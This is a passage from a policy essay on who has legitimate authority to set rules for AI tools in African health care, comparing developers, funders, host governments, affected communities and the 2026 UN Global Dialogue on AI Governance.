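The more of these conditions an institution satisfies, the stronger its claim. Openness matters most in practice, because outsiders can seldom check the other conditions directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer doesn't know what is wrong but has good reason to suspect a problem.

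*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* (Bernstein, 2015) notes that scholars have come to examine private and mixed public-private rule-makers in the same way as bodies that states create. This work is closer to the case of a programme run by a developer, a foundation and a ministry. A company will usually find the standard of legitimacy harder to meet than a state-created body does. The WTO's members can negotiate changes to its rules, whereas OpenAI's customers can mostly only accept its terms or leave.

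### The developer

A developer sees how its model behaves across all its customers, which no clinic or ministry can. If a clinic in Nairobi reports that a new version of the model confuses two malaria drugs, the developer can correct it before a nurse in Kigali makes the same mistake. The developer is also partly accountable for the system. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to send an executive to explain it to Australia's parliament. A company that will be blamed for misuse has a fair claim to forbid it.

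OpenAI's claim to set rules covers its own product. OpenAI may refuse its model to a clinic that lets software prescribe unsupervised, much as a drug company may refuse to supply a distributor it distrusts, but it isn't entitled to decide how Rwandan clinics should treat patients. When a clinic has no other usable model, however, a condition on the product can amount to a decision about care.

The main objection to developers setting the rules is that the people affected cannot contest the developers' decisions and may not learn the reasons for them. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of Congo who opened Claude saw a page saying that it was unavailable in their region. Some got around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. The Congolese digital ministry then announced that,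 after it had approached Anthropic, Claude was available. Neither side has said what the ministry asked for or what changed. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for both decisions, but Buchanan and Keohane expect an institution to justify its most consequential decisions publicly, so that critics can test the reasons.

Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, similarly argues that each government contract for an AI model sets what counts as acceptable use, and that the people affected have no formal way to dispute the terms. He was writing about the American military's use of Claude, but Rwandan patients have no better access to an agreement signed in Kigali.

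A developer also has to obey its own government. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic without notice to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, according to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*. The government lifted the order on 1 July. The order did little damage, because one model had been public for barely a week and only a few partners had the other. If another country's health ministry had built its clinics' software on either model, it would have lost access for more than two weeks because of a decision by a government its citizens did not elect.

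Investors also have more influence than patients. Vota (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding* that nothing in the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing obliges anyone to spend money in a low-income country. This is a fair warning to ministries that count on free credits, but a weaker argument against the company's legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the money and nobody else is acting.

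### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers have consulted the public in response to the criticism that nobody chose them to set the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI model should follow. The participants cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a *constitution*, a list of principles used in training, and trained an experimental model on it.

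About half of the public's principles matched Anthropic's own, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. An experimental model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. People in many countries used those models, although everyone Anthropic had consulted lived in the same country.

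OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 that year for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically. Nearly 1,000 teams in 113 countries applied. The winners produced methods for consulting people, not binding decisions. In 2025 OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people in about 19 countries to judge a model's answers to contentious questions, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement, changed some passages where people disagreed with the document, and rejected or postponed other changes.

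These exercises had some effect, but 1,000 people in 19 countries is about 53 per country, far too few to show what Kenyans think, let alone Kenyan mothers who speak little English. The questions were about how a general chatbot should behave, and did not cover when a warning should interrupt a clinical officer or who is responsible for a wrong dose. The companies also chose the participants, wrote the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so the public advised them but did not consent to anything.

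Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing a procedure from administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and considers them before deciding. OpenAI could do this before changing its rules on medical use, and send the draft to health ministries and nurses' associations in the countries where it works with clinics. OpenAI would still decide, but a Kenyan nurse could see whether it had dealt with her objection.

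### The funder

Funders have a good claim to set rules, based on results, because they can require evidence that nobody else will pay for. A developer has little reason to finance a large trial that may show its tool does not help patients, and a health ministry that cannot buy enough malaria drugs has more urgent uses for the money. Yet every country considering the tool would benefit from knowing the result. The Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial of AI Consult, which found no clear improvement in patients' health. A company selling the tool might have stopped at the favourable ratings that physicians gave to clinicians' decisions.

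The main objection is that funders mostly answer to the people who provide the money. Buchanan and Keohane use the World Bank to show why accountability alone is not enough. The Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but this did not ensure that the people its rules affected took part or had their interests considered. Similarly, a foundation can carefully examine detailed reports from a clinic it funds, while the clinic's patients have no way to scrutinize the foundation. If its trustees prioritize maternal care over mental illness, voters in Kenya or Rwanda cannot replace them.

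A clinic can at least decline a new grant, which limits the harm. Funders could also give people in the host country a formal role in choosing projects. The EVAH funders have partly done this by having the African Population and Health Research Center help run their call, though the three foundations keep the final decisions. They could add health ministry staff and patients to the panels that choose the studies, and publish the reasons for the choices.

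### The host government

The host government has legal authority over everyone in its territory, and its citizens can challenge it in ways they cannot challenge a company or a foundation. When a consumer group and a senator objected to Kenya's health agreement with the United States, they could argue in court that the public had had too little say. A Senate committee that advised against the AI Bill published its reasons, and Kenyans who disagree can vote against its elected members, which they cannot do with OpenAI's board.

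These checks work only as well as the country's courts and elections. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, won 99% of the vote in 2024, and the American organisation Freedom House rates the country as not free. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, Rwanda's signature therefore gives a developer's rules less legitimacy than the signature of a government that could lose an election.

A company should probably not ignore Rwanda's government. Buchanan and Keohane reject the argument that a veto for every state protects weak countries from strong ones. They argue that it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states are the majority in international bodies and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies. But a small state negotiating alone with a company has no majority to protect it, so its veto matters more. Though a government that its people cannot remove may be a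 poor judge of what they want, its refusal still protects them from a foreign company whose rules they also had no part in making.

#### When a developer should refuse

A more serious objection is that a government may use its authority to abuse people. Suppose that after a protest, police order a clinic network to have its AI tool flag every patient with a gunshot wound. The order may be lawful, but a developer that forbids surveillance would protect patients by refusing to allow this use of its model.

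Developers sometimes refuse governments. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic rejected American military contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is contesting the label in court. Anthropic's own government could hurt the company far more than Rwanda could.

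But companies also give way to governments. In February 2024 an Indian minister said that Google's Gemini had broken Indian law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google said it had moved quickly to address the problem, and soon afterwards it limited Gemini's answers about elections. Google wanted to keep operating in India, so it gave Indian users little protection against government pressure.

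A developer that can refuse a government's request to help with surveillance can also refuse a reasonable request, such as one for error rates in Kinyarwanda, and claim that both refusals are principled. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of minimal moral acceptability offers a way to distinguish the two. The developer should refuse orders that would violate basic human rights and comply with other lawful orders, even those it thinks unwise. It should also publish its refusals, unless doing so would endanger someone, so that people outside the company and the government can know which kind of order it rejected.

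#### Who bears the cost of adoption?

Governments can also commit their citizens to a technology in ways that suit its seller. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told the news site Rest of World that Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic "looks like a good deal" because Rwandans will get training and the government can improve its services. According to iAfrica, he thinks it actually gives Anthropic an easy way to have someone else absorb "the cost of adoption", and that many people will have to use the technology as a result. He told Devex that the agreement was more about adoption than local capacity, and called it a form of "market capture".

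His argument depends on what the state contributes even when the licence is free. A company entering a new market normally has to find customers, train them and persuade them to change how they work. Under the agreement, Anthropic supplies training and credits, but the state contributes its employees' time, rewrites procedures around the tool and backs it with official authority. A nurse cannot ignore software that her ministry has put into every health centre as easily as she could ignore an advertisement.

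"Market capture" looks like an exaggeration for Rwanda alone. The 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers would cost about $480,000 a year at the American price of $20 a month, a tiny sum for Anthropic. The agreement may be worth more to the company as an example to show other governments. For Rwanda, that sum is a real expense, and once it had to pay, it would have to consider whether teachers could still manage without the tool.

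Rwanda also benefits. Its developers learn skills that partly transfer to other models, and a free trial is a cheap way to find out whether a tool is worth buying. The bargain is fair if the ministry can in practice say no at the end. A Tech Policy Press article doubts that it can, asking who could renegotiate if the terms are not binding but the dependency is. The article also praises Kigali as one of East Africa's most deliberate governments in adopting technology, so it criticizes the arrangement more than the government's competence.

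In September, Rwanda's Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva set out three questions for deciding whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market (Whitehead, 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Other governments have similar worries. *Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that the governments of Africa's four largest technology economies have all drafted strategies in which they admit to depending too heavily on American companies.

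Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute (2026) points out that the government's own claim to speak for its citizens has a weakness, since politicians can announce a partnership for immediate credit while the costs fall on later governments and on people who "will live with systems they never chose". A partial remedy would be for the government to publish the tool's annual cost after the free period before signing, so that parliament can debate the price while the government can still easily refuse.

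### Affected communities

Patients and health workers have the most direct claim to set the rules, because they are harmed if a rule is wrong and often notice the harm first. A nurse, for example, will notice that a tool misreads Kinyarwanda abbreviations long before an auditor in another city sees a pattern.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives outside groups an important role because information scattered among many people can restrain an institution. Suppose a nurse knows about the misread abbreviations, a programmer knows that the model changed in March, and a journalist has a copy of the contract. The partners cannot tell when the three will share what they know, so they have a reason to behave as if it could happen at any time. The campaign over Kenya's health agreement worked partly in this way. ICTworks reports that nearly 50 African civil society organisations urged heads of state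 to demand fairer terms from the United States.

Communities can also run technology themselves. In Mankosi, a rural part of South Africa's Eastern Cape, telecom companies saw little profit, so residents worked with university researchers to build a solar-powered wireless network. They run it through a cooperative, and Mbaya notes that South Africa's regulator exempted the cooperative from the usual licence. It helped that the residents had an organisation that could decide for them and a regulator that accommodated it, both of which a clinic's patients usually lack.

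It is hard to know who speaks for a community. Most campaign groups are unelected, and some depend on foreign grants. A chief or a village committee may speak for men and ignore the women who bring children to the clinic. Patients also disagree. A woman with HIV may want her notes kept away from any foreign company, while her neighbour may want the best available advice and not care which country the computer is in. Neither can easily judge whether a tool's error rate is acceptable without help from someone who understands how the tool was tested.

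Buchanan and Keohane do not require everyone affected to take part. They think civil society groups are best at monitoring institutions, and legislatures are better placed to impose penalties. For Horizon 1000, patients' groups and nurses could then see the audits and complain publicly, and Rwanda's parliament could call the ministry and its partners to explain. This would be a modest role for the people with the most at stake, but groups could start as soon as the partners published the audits.

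### What governments said in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The Dialogue does not replace existing forums such as the G7 and the OECD. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

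UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A seat is a form of participation, but it is worth less if someone else has already written the agenda. Orembo says the safety session was about making national frameworks compatible, which left little room to discuss what safety means. She reports three objections from governments:

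- A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards.
- A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.
- Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold most AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

Pakistan's complaint is about participation, and a wider committee could partly answer it. Costa Rica's complaint is harder to answer because it also undermines claims based on results. If the companies and countries that own the computers do most of the testing, other governments cannot easily check whether the rules are working. South Africa's demand is reasonable, though its own attempt at such a framework went badly. iAfrica reports that South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April after the AI tools that helped to write it had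 invented citations.

Governments and other groups had already expressed different priorities during the preparations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments may care less about safety, or they may be unable to do much about it without trained staff.

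The participants also differed on human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Statements by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law. This difference matters for legitimacy because Buchanan and Keohane require any rule-maker, at a minimum, to respect basic rights. However, one short statement is weak evidence of a government's policy, and Japan's statement did not mention human rights either.

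According to EJIL: Talk!, the Dialogue is more likely to produce commitments on universal access to AI and on governments' ability to set conditions for that access. These two goals can conflict, because a health minister who badly needs a tool is in a poor position to insist on an audit before accepting it.

Civil society groups wanted more. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* called for a rights-based approach led by the Global South. Before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wrote in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the UN is the only forum where every member country has an equal seat, but that it should be judged by what follows. They asked for a short list of tasks, named people in charge from different regions, regular reports, and a formal way for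 outsiders to submit evidence. Without these measures, Pakistan could repeat its complaint in New York without anyone having been required to respond.

### Speed, expertise and a wider membership

Technical standards may affect clinics sooner than a UN declaration, because regulators can write them into law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards for the most capable AI models, with help from government safety institutes. It rates each group on its responsiveness to changes in AI, its legitimacy (a broad range of participants and endorsement by the relevant countries) and its technical expertise.

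| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

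The signatories are the European Union and ten countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. They can agree faster because they have similar values and their own testing staff. The inclusive group is modelled on the AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, where national delegations have equal votes. The committee's members include Egypt, India and Brazil. It works slowly and typically revises a standard only every five years. It also charges for most of its standards, so a small country could have to buy a copy of a standard it voted on.

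The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The low rating for expertise is the most doubtful, since German and Canadian engineers would know just as much on a committee that included Egyptians. A larger committee may well use their knowledge less efficiently, but that is mainly a problem of speed. The paper also says the three arrangements could operate side by side.

The examples in the last column are more troubling. Interpretability research, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, is highly technical, yet it goes to the group rated lowest for expertise. Safety thresholds go to the group rated lowest for legitimacy. Setting a threshold requires technical knowledge, but it also means deciding how much risk people should accept, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

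For dangers that cross borders, such as weapons, countries probably do need a common threshold, and a small expert group may have to propose one quickly. Even then, countries outside the group should be able to see its reasons and ask for a change. A foreign threshold is harder to justify for a clinic tool in Rwanda. The country's health ministry should decide what error rate is acceptable, after hearing from the nurses and patients who will live with the errors.
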